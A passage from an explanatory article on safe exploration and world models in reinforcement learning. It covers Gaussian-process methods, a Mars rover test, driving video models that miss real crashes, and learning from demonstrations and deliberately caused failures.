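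|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Standard ($L$ = 1.73) | 8 | 100% | 0 | 5.6 |
| Double integrator | Much vaguer initial model | 11 | 100% | 0 | 33.6 |
| Double integrator | $L$ = 1.90 | 10 | 100% | 0 | 8.4 |
| Double integrator | $L$ = 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Double integrator | Almost nothing known exactly at the start | 1 | 0.04% | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Pendulum | Standard ($L$ = 3.00) | 14 | 52% | 6.4 | 24.9 |
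| Pendulum | $L$ = 4.00 | 1 | 8.6% | 23.1 | 27.4 |

Safe data did improve the model of the hazardous region. In the standard double integrator, a typical state-action pair started with 12 false next states. By the end, the model allowed none inside the true zone but still allowed an average of 5.6 per pair outside it. With the much vaguer initial model, a pair could start with as many as 316 false next states, and about 34 remained. This is a favourable case because the point responds to a push in the same way everywhere, including in the hazardous region, whereas a car responds differently once it loses its grip.

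Exploration was very sensitive to $L$, whose true value for the double integrator is 1.73. Overestimating it by 10% only slowed the agent down, but overestimating it by 16% stopped the agent almost at once. The reason is probably the same as for the car with whole-number speeds. On a grid, the nearest untried action is a full step away, and if the assumed change over that step is large enough, the neighbouring data rule out very little.

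On the pendulum, the agent found only about half of the truly safe pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that safe exploration may be unable to reach the rest, or that their approximate method of discarding next states may have stopped too soon. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. On a third task, in which a vehicle moving at constant speed steers around an obstacle, the agent found 96% of the true zone in 10 rounds.

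In the first two tasks, the initial model was a ball of possible next states centred on the true one, so it always included the true state. A real developer can't build a model that way. Yang and colleagues suggest starting from plausible ranges for physical quantities such as mass and friction, or from a statistical model calibrated on existing data.

They suggest starting with an overestimate of $L$ and lowering it until the result is reasonable, without going below the true value. But the zone tends to grow as $L$ falls, even below the true value, so a larger zone isn't evidence that the estimate is valid. They also describe estimating $L$ from the steepest changes in existing data. This method extrapolates beyond the steepest change in the sample, but it would still depend on whether the sample resembles the dangerous states, and the car's data from slow driving didn't resemble them.

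### Gaussian processes and a rover on Mars

Many methods replace the fixed slope with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for every input $z$, whether or not anyone has tested it. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a function that sets how closely the values at two inputs are related. The agent then treats everything in the range

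$$\mu(z) \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(z)$$

as possible, where $\beta$ sets how cautious it is. For the true value to lie in this range with high probability, someone has to choose a suitable kernel and supply an upper bound on how irregular the true function is. That bound has the same role as the car's maximum slope, and it can be wrong in the same way.

SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, uses this range to determine where a rover may go. The effect of each move on the rover's position is known, but the height of the ground is not. The rover may enter a new state only if that state is safe in the worst case, can be reached from a state already classified as safe, and has a safe route back. SafeMDP identifies the permitted states where a favourable measurement would prove at least one more state safe, and sends the rover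 to the most uncertain of them.

The paper proves that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and finds the whole safely reachable area, to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. The guarantee requires a smooth safety measure, a starting area known to be safe, and moves with predictable results.

The test used real elevation data from a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. When the rover wasn't required to have a return route, it soon got stuck, as Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had. When it ignored the limit on slopes, it crossed the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe move. Another version obeyed every safety rule but didn't look for measurements that could expand the safe area,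 and it explored only a small part of that area.

This tested the method more than its guarantee, because the rover used a fixed value of $\beta$ that was less cautious than the proof requires. According to the paper, the kernel's settings also had to be tuned for the rover to be both safe and effective. The outcome still followed the pattern of the braking test. The rover took no measurements inside the crater, and it left some safe ground nearby unexplored because the model had too little data for confident predictions about that ground.

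In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues applied Gaussian processes to systems with unknown dynamics, which is closer to the problem of learning a simulator. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method certifies safety with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling as a stable system settles towards its target. The agent collects data where it can show that this quantity falls, improves its model and policy, and gradually expands the safe region.

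According to *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, this method has a theoretical guarantee and learns safely on small tasks such as balancing an inverted pendulum. However, according to *ActSafe*, the method assumes access to a generative simulator, which the learner can query at any state it chooses. An agent learning online in the real world has no such simulator.

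*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) combines a Gaussian process with step-by-step planning. The agent computes the range of states it might reach along the whole predicted path, and every plan must end in a set of states known to be safe. If the agent finds no better plan at the next step, it can still finish the old one. This keeps it safe with high probability, but doesn't ensure that it goes where its model most needs data.

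### Looking for uncertainty inside the safe set

*ActSafe* adds a deliberate search for information. It keeps a set of plausible models and allows a policy only if the expected safety cost stays within a set limit under the worst of them. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that would encounter the most uncertainty under the plausible model most favourable to exploration. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises reward.

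The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics, random disturbances with a known distribution, and at least one policy that is safe from the start. Under those conditions, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with high probability. After enough episodes, the agent also finds a policy close to the best one it could reach by expanding the safe set. The number of episodes required by the proof can be enormous. It grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length raises it at least 64-fold.

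On two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe was much faster in practice than the proof suggests. With a Gaussian process as its model, it explored for ten episodes and incurred no safety penalties. A version that planned with the model's average prediction instead of the worst case did incur penalties, as did OPAX, an algorithm that explores without regard for safety. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

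ActSafe works in episodes, so the agent returns to a starting state after each attempt. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) study an agent that has to learn in a single continuous run without these resets, as a car on a real track might. This makes useful data harder to collect, because an agent with unknown dynamics can't steer exactly to the states where it needs data.

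One approach is to make every plan informative whether or not it succeeds. A plan must be safe and end in a known safe set under every plausible model, and it must pass through a state with high uncertainty under at least one of them. If the agent reaches that state, it gets the data it set out to collect. If it ends up far from the planned path, the model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the agent can learn from the difference.

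The argument depends on how fast small errors can grow. If the model is accurate to within $\epsilon_c$ at every point along a path and random disturbances are at most $\tilde\eta$, then after $h$ steps the true and planned paths differ by at most

$$(\epsilon_c + \tilde\eta)\,\big(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1}\big)$$

For example, with $L = 1.5$, an accuracy of 1 centimetre and no disturbances, the paths can differ by at most 1.13 metres after 10 steps. If the agent is 2 metres off course by then, it must have passed a point where the model's error was more than a centimetre. After 20 steps the limit is 66 metres, so accuracy at each step guarantees little about long simulations.

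Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their agent stays safe at all times and finishes exploring after a finite number of rounds. By then, it can verify every safe policy that connects continuously to the ones it started with, except those that come too close to the constraints. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with known bounds, limited disturbances, and a safe starting set within which the agent can steer to any state.

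They also prove a lower limit on how much data any algorithm needs for this kind of guarantee. For one common kernel, the number of samples has to grow at least in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{B}{\epsilon}\right)^{n/2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\epsilon$ is related to the accuracy required, $B$ is the bound on irregularity and $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state. If the logarithm is 4, each extra dimension doubles the last factor. It is 16 for a car described by 4 numbers, and about a million for a robot described by 20. This is a worst-case result, and many real systems have structure that makes them easier to learn. But it suggests that smoothness alone won't be enough for a complicated robot.

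The practical algorithm SageDynX avoids much of this work by learning only what the task requires. It compares the best reward possible under any plausible model with the reward it can already guarantee, and stops exploring once the two are close. In simulations of a racing car and a drone, its total shortfall relative to an agent with perfect knowledge was about a tenth of the shortfall of two simpler methods. This result is good for driving but mixed for building a simulator, because SageDynX saves time by leaving even parts of the safe region unexplored.

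### World models made of neural networks

Gaussian processes become impractical with large datasets and camera images, so two of these papers replace them with an ensemble of neural-network world models. Each network learns from the agent's data, and the papers use the disagreement between the networks' predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

CERL, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, evaluates each policy in each of its world models and uses the highest predicted cost. It also adds a penalty that grows to infinity as this cost approaches the limit, which keeps the policy some distance below the limit. This is how CERL stayed within the cost limit throughout training on Safety Gym.

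The paper acknowledges that the conditions for a formal guarantee are hard to meet in practice. One of them is that the ensemble can represent the true dynamics. The budget of 25 per episode also limits only the average cost, so the agent could meet it and still enter hazards regularly. And CERL isn't designed to expand the set of policies it treats as safe. It shows that an agent can learn from camera images with few violations, but not how far safe experience can extend a world model.

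*ActSafe* does try to expand the safe set from camera images, but its experiments begin with 200,000 steps of data collection, less than 5% of all the data, in which the agent isn't penalized for being unsafe. The paper explains that a network with random initial weights can't ensure safety without some prior knowledge, and compares this phase to collecting data under supervision. Afterwards, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the methods it was compared with and earned slightly less reward than the strongest of them.

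The Gaussian-process version began with an assumption about smoothness and one safe policy, whereas the neural-network version began with those 200,000 steps of unrestricted experience, which probably included plenty of hazards. Its world model could therefore learn about danger before safe exploration began, so its success isn't evidence that a neural network can learn where danger begins from safe experience alone.

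### What the guarantees omit

All of these guarantees stop at the boundary of the safe region. Safe exploration can ideally cover the whole approach to danger, the outermost of the three layers, but must stop where unrecoverable states begin. Past that point the theory gives only ranges that widen with distance, such as 3.3 to 16.7 metres for the car. The method of Prajapat and colleagues ends when the agent can no longer safely reach any state from which it would learn much. Stopping there is sensible for a controller, but it leaves a simulator meant to predict accidents without most of the information it needs.

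Some safe states are also out of reach. Yang and colleagues note that the largest feasible zone can consist of separate parts, and that exploration will probably find only the part it starts in. Prajapat and colleagues exclude disconnected safe policies from their guarantee for the same reason. Suppose a machine shakes itself apart between 1,000 and 1,500 revolutions per minute but runs smoothly at 2,000. An agent that starts at 500 and raises the speed in small, safe steps will stop just short of 1,000 and never discover the higher range. Its simulator will lack data on that useful range as well as on the dangerous one. Someone who knew about the higher range could start a second round of exploration there.

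The smoothness assumption fails when objects collide. Suppose a ball rolls towards a wall at 3 m/s, and a simulator predicts its motion a tenth of a second ahead. If the ball starts 30.1 centimetres away, it doesn't reach the wall and is still moving towards it at 3 m/s. If it starts 29.9 centimetres away, it has just bounced and is moving away at nearly the same speed. A 2-millimetre difference in starting position changes the velocity by almost 6 m/s, so $L$ would have to be about 3,000. Smaller differences would require an even larger $L$, and no finite value is enough. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* gives a discontinuous safety measure as an example where safety is impossible to guarantee without prior knowledge.

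The car in the braking test avoided this problem because its assumption applied only to the stopping distance, which is smooth, and the wall was off limits. That works when any contact is an accident. But a robot that walks or picks things up has to make contact constantly, and the same touch can be harmless at one speed and break something at another. The theorems in *ActSafe* and in the work of Prajapat and colleagues assume Lipschitz dynamics, so they don't cover such impacts.

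## What a model predicts where accidents are missing from its data

In the braking test, the car had a range of possible stopping distances for speeds it couldn't safely test, and the width of that range was a warning. A video world model usually gives no such warning. Where it lacks data on accidents, it can generate a few seconds of footage that look like an ordinary drive ending safely.

Some errors are easier to spot than others. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, shows how a small world model's images and predicted rewards drift far from the real ones as a prediction moves beyond what the model knows. A viewer can often see such a video going wrong, but has no reason to doubt a video with a realistic, safe ending.

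The most direct evidence on whether these models wrongly predict safe endings comes from driving. In a 2026 preprint, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested two existing models on footage from just before real crashes. They also trained a third model partly on accident videos to see whether that would correct the error.

The drivers who record training data for such models resolve most conflicts before anyone gets hurt, so nearly all the dangerous moments in their recordings end well. The model therefore learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases that turned out fine, which the researchers call survivorship bias.

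Suppose a dataset has 1,000 moments when a van pulls out in front of the camera, and the driver brakes every time. The data includes the gap reopening after each one, but never what happens if the driver keeps going. A model trained on it may learn that gaps reopen whatever the driver does. A log that omits a safety filter's corrections can cause the same kind of error. The limited car in the first section had a different problem, because its logs contained no skids at all.

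### Two models that look good on ordinary driving

Vista and GEM each generate 25 frames of video from an image of the road and a planned path for the car. *Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained its model on about 1,740 hours of driving from around the world. *GEM* (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2024) used 3,211 hours of driving, plus footage from drones and from cameras worn by people.

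Both models do well on the usual measures. Viewers preferred Vista to general-purpose video generators in more than 70% of comparisons of visual quality and motion plausibility. When Hassan and colleagues asked people to compare short clips from GEM and Vista, 76 of 116 responses rated them equally realistic. Automatic scores compare generated footage with real footage that is mostly routine driving, so they barely test whether a model can predict a crash.

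### A hundred crashes

The Wisconsin researchers took 100 crashes from MM-AU, a collection of 11,727 accident videos shot from inside vehicles. The car carrying the camera was involved in all 100 collisions. *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024) introduced MM-AU, which draws on older accident datasets and on sites such as YouTube.

Each model generated one video from each of four starting points, about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. For each video, it received one image and the path the filming car actually took, but no information about how anyone else would move. The researchers labelled each video by hand as a collision or no collision, with the models' names hidden and the videos in random order.

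At half a second before impact, Vista predicted the collision in 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%. The researchers' own neutral world model (NWM), trained on roughly equal parts routine driving and MM-AU footage, predicted it in 86%. With 100 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 5% to 16% for Vista and from 78% to 91% for NWM, so chance can't explain the difference. Vista and GEM also predicted few of the collisions from the earlier starting points.

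Half a second before a crash, most drivers can no longer avoid it. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared slows by only 4 metres per second in that time. Because the outcome is largely determined by then, a model's failure to predict the crash from that point is harder to excuse.

The labels record only whether a collision happened. A video counts as correct even if the cars hit each other at the wrong speed or angle. The preprint mentions plausible dents and camera shake in some of NWM's videos but doesn't measure them, so the 86% is weak evidence of how well NWM models the physics of an impact.

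### How the collisions disappear

The researchers sorted the collision-free videos at half a second by how the crash was avoided. In the most common type for both Vista and GEM, the filming car left the path it was given, for example by slowing or stopping in time. In another common type, the gap stopped closing, either because the other vehicle matched the car's speed or because the whole scene froze. These two types made up nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In the rest of the misses, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded from view.

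In one scene, the filming car and a van crossing the road collide. Vista predicted that the van would vanish, while GEM predicted that the filming car would stop. In another, the filming car runs into the car ahead. Vista predicted that the lead car would match the filming car's speed, and GEM predicted that it would accelerate away.

A car that leaves its path in the model's video is a particular problem for planning. Planning requires a prediction of what happens if the car keeps going, but the model shows what happens if it brakes, perhaps accurately. One would expect this substitution from a model that had learned drivers' reactions as if they were part of the physics.

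Another possible explanation is that Vista follows any unusual path poorly, whether or not the path leads to a crash. It learned to follow commanded paths from nuScenes, a small dataset of routine city driving, because its larger dataset had no record of the drivers' actions. The result for a planner would be the same, but the remedy could be different.

Gao and colleagues suggested using Vista's uncertainty to judge actions. Their method generates several predictions for the same action and scores the action lower the more they differ. On driving data that Vista hadn't trained on, scores fell as the researchers moved the planned path further from the one the driver took. The method would miss a crash if all the predictions showed the same safe ending. The Wisconsin experiment generated only one video per case, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

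### False alarms

A model that predicted a crash in every clip would catch all the real ones, so the researchers also tested the models on 50 collision-free clips from MM-AU that look like the accident footage. NWM predicted a collision in four of them (8%), and Vista and GEM in one each (2%). These counts are too small to measure the difference well. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model predicted a collision in more than 1%.

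These clips were an easy test, because each MM-AU clip came from the earliest part of its video, before anything unusual had happened. Near misses would be a harder test, because they can look just as dangerous as crashes half a second ahead and still end safely. Without them, it's unclear whether NWM distinguishes collision courses from close passes or predicts a crash whenever another vehicle is very near.

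The second possibility is hard to dismiss because NWM sees only one image, and a still image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Vista can use up to three frames but received only one in this test. Gao and colleagues found that adding a second and third frame cut the error in Vista's predicted path on nuScenes by 46%.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when crashes are rare. Suppose one moment in 1,000 comes half a second before a collision. If a model catches 86% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, only about one in 13 of the crashes it predicts would be real. Crash clips made up 41% of NWM's training samples, far above their share of real driving. Training on so many crashes could make the model overestimate how likely a crash is, as could replaying failures more often than they occur.

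### From a missed crash to a bad decision

Suppose a planner must choose between two actions. The fast one is worth 10 but has a 20% chance of causing a collision, which subtracts 100, so its true expected value is −10. The cautious one is worth 8 and never causes a collision.

The planner doesn't know these values. It runs each action through a world model many times, counts how often the video shows a collision and subtracts the expected cost. With Vista's rates, the model shows 9% of the real collisions and adds a false one in 2% of the safe cases. The fast action then appears to have a collision risk of

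$$0.2 \times 0.09 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 3.4\%$$

and a value of 6.6. The cautious action loses 2 points to false collisions and scores 6.0, so the planner picks the fast one. The table gives the same calculation for each model, using its rate at half a second and its false-collision rate on MM-AU clips.

| Model | Apparent risk of fast action | Value of fast action | Value of cautious action | Choice |
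|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 20% | −10 | 8 | Cautious |
| Vista | 3.4% | 6.6 | 6.0 | Fast |
| GEM | 4.0% | 6.0 | 6.0 | Tie |
| NWM | 23.6% | −13.6 | 0 | Cautious |

If $r$ is the share of real collisions that a model predicts and $f$ is its rate of false ones, the fast action's apparent advantage is

$$2 - 20\,(r - f)$$

A perfect model has $r - f = 1$. For Vista the difference is 0.07, so the planner chooses as if the penalty for a collision were 7 instead of 100. For NWM the difference is 0.78, equivalent to a penalty of 78. NWM's values are still far from the true ones, but they are in the right order.

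A developer could try to correct for this by raising the collision penalty. With Vista's rates, a penalty of about 1,430 would restore the true difference between the two actions. But the developer would need to know $r$, which takes a set of real crashes to measure and could vary between kinds of crashes.

### Tests on actual choices

The researchers also tested whether better predictions led to better choices. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded driving scenes. Two driving policies each proposed a path, and the researchers kept 200 scenes in which one path scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Each policy had the better path in half of them.

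The world model generated a video for each path, and a formula turned the video into a score:

$$R = S \cdot \frac{5M + 5P + 2K}{12}$$

$M$ measures how long the car keeps a safe distance, $P$ measures progress and $K$ measures comfort. $S$ is 1 unless the video shows another road user coming within about half a metre of the car, in which case $S$ is at most 0.5, and lower the sooner this happens.

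A missed collision can distort this score in two ways. First, the dangerous path keeps its full $S$. Second, the formula rewards either progress or slowing down, depending on what the same world model predicts will happen if the car continues. If that prediction looks safe, the formula penalizes braking for lack of progress.

Paths chosen with Vista scored 0.637 on average, and those chosen with NWM scored 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959. Because the worse paths all scored below 0.2, choosing at random would have scored between 0.48 and 0.58. By the same reasoning, Vista found the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and NWM in 77% to 82%. Vista's predictions therefore helped somewhat, even in scenes chosen to be difficult.

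In the last test, a safety operator drove a real van slowly along a controlled route while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across its path. There were six trials, some in snow and some with the dummy emerging from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the researchers selected five images taken before the crossing, when the right choice was to continue, and five taken during it, when the right choice was to brake.

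Before the crossing, Vista made the right choice in all 30 cases and NWM in 27. NWM's three mistakes were all choosing to brake slightly early, in the last image before the dummy moved. During the crossing, NWM chose to brake in all 30 cases and Vista in only 9. In one of those 30 cases, NWM scored continuing at 0.06 and braking at 0.98, while Vista scored them at 0.75 and 0.59.

This is good evidence that Vista's safe endings can lead to dangerous choices, but weaker evidence that NWM is ready to help drive a car. The 60 images came from only six runs, and the researchers didn't compare NWM with a simple rule such as braking for any pedestrian near the path. NWM also never controlled the van, because it takes about 23 seconds to generate one video.

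### Whether the accident videos made the difference

The researchers attribute NWM's results to accident videos combined with a new training loss, which gives extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. They tested removing only the loss, and they measured how closely vehicles in the video followed paths the researchers had drawn, not how many crashes the model predicted. They didn't train a version of NWM on routine driving alone. Doing so would show how much the accident videos contributed, and it should take no more than the roughly 1,500 GPU-hours that NWM needed.

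Vista provides some evidence that the loss alone doesn't explain the missed crashes. Its loss gives extra weight to regions where the predicted motion is wrong, such as moving vehicles, but the model still missed 91% of the crashes.

Vista, GEM and NWM all began as Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator trained on huge amounts of web footage, so a better starting model isn't the explanation either. Whatever the generator learned about collisions from that footage didn't close the gap in Vista or GEM. Later training on routine driving might have erased some useful knowledge, but the preprint reports no test of the original generator on crashes that would settle this.

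GEM does not fully fit the explanation that models fail because they have never seen an accident, since its training data included about 20 hours from two accident datasets, DoTA and CarCrashDataset. MM-AU draws on the same two datasets, so GEM may have trained on some of the test scenes. NWM trained on 6,194 crash clips of about 4 seconds each, or roughly 7 hours in total.

GEM may therefore have had more accident footage than NWM, yet it predicted only 12% of the crashes. The accident datasets made up about 0.6% of GEM's driving data, while crash clips made up 41% of NWM's data. This fits the earlier point that rare accidents barely affect the average loss. However, Hassan and colleagues filtered out blurry clips, which may have removed some crashes.

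NWM also generates its videos differently. At each step, it compares its own output $v_{\text{NWM}}$ with the output $v_{\text{ref}}$ of the original Stable Video Diffusion, and uses

$$v = v_{\text{ref}} + g\,(v_{\text{NWM}} - v_{\text{ref}})$$

The factor $g$ rises from 1 in the first frame to 9 in the last. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever NWM's training changed, which may include a tendency to show crashes. Vista and GEM used their standard guidance settings of 2.5 and 1.5, so some of NWM's advantage could come from its guidance setting.

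The path given to the models may also have revealed the crash. NWM receives the path as four positions, taken from frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. The frames seem to be about a sixth of a second apart, because the researchers report that rounding to the nearest frame shifted a starting point by at most a twelfth of a second. If so, when a prediction starts half a second before impact, even the first position would come after the crash.

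NWM was trained on similar paths from other accidents, so it could infer a collision from a sudden stop or a sideways jolt in the recorded path. Stops in the training data for Vista and GEM were mostly ordinary braking, which might explain some of the videos in which the filming car stops in time.

The NAVSIM and dummy tests don't have this problem, because none of the candidate paths came from a car that had crashed. NWM still did better than Vista on both. The accident videos are probably the main reason, but the gap between 9% and 86% may overstate how much they help on their own.

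### What accident footage leaves out

Accident videos rarely come with a record of what the driver did, so the researchers estimated each car's path from the images using Hassan and colleagues' method. On ordinary nuScenes driving, that method was off by an average of about 1.6 metres, or 0.48 metres with the overall scale corrected. The error may be larger when a crash shakes the camera. The researchers also smoothed the paths, which spreads a sudden stop over the surrounding frames.

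An estimated path also mixes causes with effects. If another car pushes the filming car sideways, the training data records the movement as though the driver had chosen it. Steering and brake records would separate the driver's actions from the effects of the push.

The labels contain errors too. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes an MM-AU video whose label puts the end of the accident at frame 140, although the motorcycle involved doesn't come to rest until frame 186. The label also gives speeding as the cause, but the more direct cause seems to be that the motorcycle was going the wrong way. Timing errors matter for a test that starts half a second before the labelled impact.

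Each video also shows only the course of action that ended in a crash, but a planner needs data on whether braking or swerving would have worked. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, identify this lack of successful alternatives as a major obstacle to training on collisions. They had no access to real collision data, so they generated about 1,900 artificial scenarios and kept only those in which at least one path avoided the crash. These scenarios consist of vehicle positions on a map, so a video model can't learn from them what a crash looks like. Engineered driving simulators can also supply images.

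Many accidents leave no footage. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that police records miss 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes. Even a large American study that fitted cars with recording equipment captured only one or two thousand crashes over millions of miles, most of them minor. Web videos come from drivers who had a camera and chose to share the footage, so they probably overrepresent dramatic crashes.

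NWM could learn from accidents only because cameras had already recorded thousands of drivers crashing. Researchers have found similar optimism in the predictions of robot models, but a new type of robot has no such recordings. To correct the optimism, its developers have to record failures themselves or cause them on purpose.

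## Demonstrations and deliberately caused failures

An agent needs to explore less if an expert can demonstrate the task. For example, a computer can record a pilot's controls and the helicopter's resulting motion, and a simulator trained on that record should be accurate wherever the pilot usually flies. Abbeel and Ng (2005) proved in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that, with enough demonstrations, an agent can roughly match its teacher without exploring on purpose.

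They were reacting to algorithms that send a system into poorly modeled states until its model is accurate everywhere it can go. On a helicopter those states include ones that lead to a crash, and in a chemical plant the same strategy could cause an explosion. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Record a teacher doing the task many times and note the teacher's average reward.
2. Fit a model to all the data so far and find the policy that earns the most reward in that model.
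3. Run this policy on the real system. If it does about as well as the teacher, stop. Otherwise, add the new data and go back to step 2.

Every policy the agent runs is its best attempt at the task, given what it knows. The proof that this is enough uses a result called the simulation lemma. Let $U(\pi)$ be the total reward a policy really earns over $H$ steps and $\hat U(\pi)$ the total that the model predicts. Call a state-action pair well modeled if the model's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most $\varepsilon$, and let $\eta$ be the chance that a run includes a pair that isn't. If the reward per step is at most $R_{\max}$, then

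$$|U(\pi) - \hat U(\pi)| \;\le\; H^2\varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}$$

For a task of 100 steps with a maximum reward of 1 per step and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the right-hand side is $1 + 100\eta$. Suppose the teacher earns 80. After enough demonstrations, the model's estimate for the teacher is also about 80, so the best policy in the model is predicted to earn at least 80. If that policy earns only 69 in reality, the model's prediction was at least 11 points too high. By the lemma, $\eta$ is then at least 0.1, so at least one run in ten must have reached a badly modeled pair. Those runs supply the data that the model lacked. Abbeel and Ng show that this can happen only a limited number of times before the model has no such errors left, at least for systems with finitely many states or with dynamics linear in known features.

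### What each correction costs

The model improves when a policy does worse than predicted, which happens because the policy went somewhere the model was wrong. For example, a teacher might take every bend at 15 metres per second, and a model fitted to those laps might predict that the car would get round faster at 25. When the agent tries 25, the car spins, and the data from that spin corrects the model.

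The theorem limits the number of disappointing policies but not how bad each one is. Rewards can't be negative, so a crash loses at most the points that the run could have earned, and every run starts with the helicopter intact. The agent also runs each policy many times before it refits the model. For the 100-step task, with an allowed shortfall of 10 points, the proof for finite systems requires more than 12,800 runs per policy. Nobody would use that many in practice, but a policy that crashes on one run in ten would still crash repeatedly before the agent refitted the model.

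Abbeel and Ng argue that policies meant to do a task well are gentler than policies meant to explore. They had flown dozens of the first kind on their helicopter, and none had jerked it back and forth on purpose. Their first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring by hand. He moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

This is a good reason to use the method on a helicopter, but it makes the method a poor source of data about crashes. If the first policy matches the teacher, the agent stops, and its model may have been trained on no failures. The proof requires only a few good demonstrations among many bad ones, though, and the bad ones may be more valuable for a simulator.

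### Starting from a safe controller, or from recorded violations

The teacher can also be a simple controller that keeps a system stable and does little else. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, begin with 8,000 steps from such a controller, which is less than three minutes for a machine that takes 50 readings a second. They train five small neural networks on those steps. As in Koller and colleagues' method, every plan must end in a region the agent already treats as safe, but here the plan must be safe under all five networks' predictions. The region grows as the agent collects data.

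In four simulated tasks, this agent generally violated constraints far less often than five other methods did. Two of those methods, including the filter of Dalal and colleagues, started with data that deliberately included violations. Safe starting data can therefore be enough for cautious learning, although it didn't prevent every accident. Balancing a pole on a cart was especially hard because the upright position is unstable, and a slightly larger region soon includes states the agent can't recover from. Gronauer and colleagues describe collecting data around unstable states as an unsolved problem and acknowledge that their networks are accurate only where there is data. Such a model's information about failure comes from the accidents that the safety method didn't prevent.

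In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) deliberately included failures in the starting data. Their world model learns to navigate from camera images in simulation, using 200 runs each from safe, unsafe and random policies. When they changed the proportions, the resulting policy earned high rewards but often violated constraints if most of the data were safe, and was too cautious to explore if most were unsafe. They attribute both problems to the world model, which poorly predicts how unsafe actions are when one kind of data dominates.

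The agent that had seen mostly safe driving was the one that drove recklessly. The test covered only one task, but it shows every step from missing data to bad behaviour.

With the balanced mixture, further training in the simulated world reduced the cost per episode on PointGoal2 from 7.5 to 0.23. Cao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles missing from its training data. On one task, it hit an obstacle in 10 of 20 tests before fine-tuning, 8 during it and 4 afterwards. On another task, the counts were 12, 8 and 4. The arm became safer, but it learned about the new obstacles partly by hitting them, which is broadly consistent with Abbeel and Ng's argument.

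### One action per situation

Demonstrations also don't show what other actions would have done, because a consistent demonstrator always does the same thing in a given situation. This would be true even if the demonstrator sometimes failed.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof of this. Suppose the action in every recorded situation $x$ is $\pi(x)$, and take any model $f(x,a)$ that predicts success or failure from the situation and the action. Now define a second model that ignores the action:

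$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

Suppose the drivers in the recorded data always brake for a van. A model that learns that braking reopens the gap and a model that learns that the gap reopens whatever the driver does will make identical predictions on this data, so they have the same loss, and training could produce either one. Adding deliberately caused failures doesn't necessarily help. If a robot always fumbles the blue cup, a model could learn to expect trouble with blue cups however the robot handles them.

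The record has to include different actions in the same situation, with different outcomes. If $m$ of these success-failure pairs appear among $n$ records, a model that ignores actions can do no better than give each member of a pair a 50% chance of success. Its average loss is then at least

$$\frac{2m}{n}\log 2$$

plus whatever it loses on the other records. A model that uses the action can bring its loss on the pairs close to zero. With 50 pairs among 1,000 records, ignoring the action costs at least 0.069. With 50 pairs among a million records it costs at least 0.00007, which training would hardly notice. Pairs therefore have the same weakness as the ten skids in a million transitions, and developers need to make them a reasonable share of the data.

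Xu and colleagues point out that the proof shows only what the data allow. A real network might still learn the effects of actions from related situations, and human demonstrators are never perfectly consistent. Experiments are needed to show whether existing models learn these effects.

One of their checks used a published model for ALOHA, a two-armed robot. They took 40 recorded episodes and altered the actions by freezing them, reversing their order or opening both grippers. The model's predicted value for success changed by less than 0.01. Nobody ran the altered actions, so the true outcomes are unknown, but a robot is unlikely to do equally well with both grippers open.

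### Spoiling successful runs

To repair such models, Xu and colleagues use a method called CureWM, which keeps the actions of a successful demonstration up to a chosen moment and then introduces a mistake. The robot might overshoot its approach, grip too weakly, tilt its wrist, let go too early, let the object slip, or shake on contact. Each mistake comes in several strengths.

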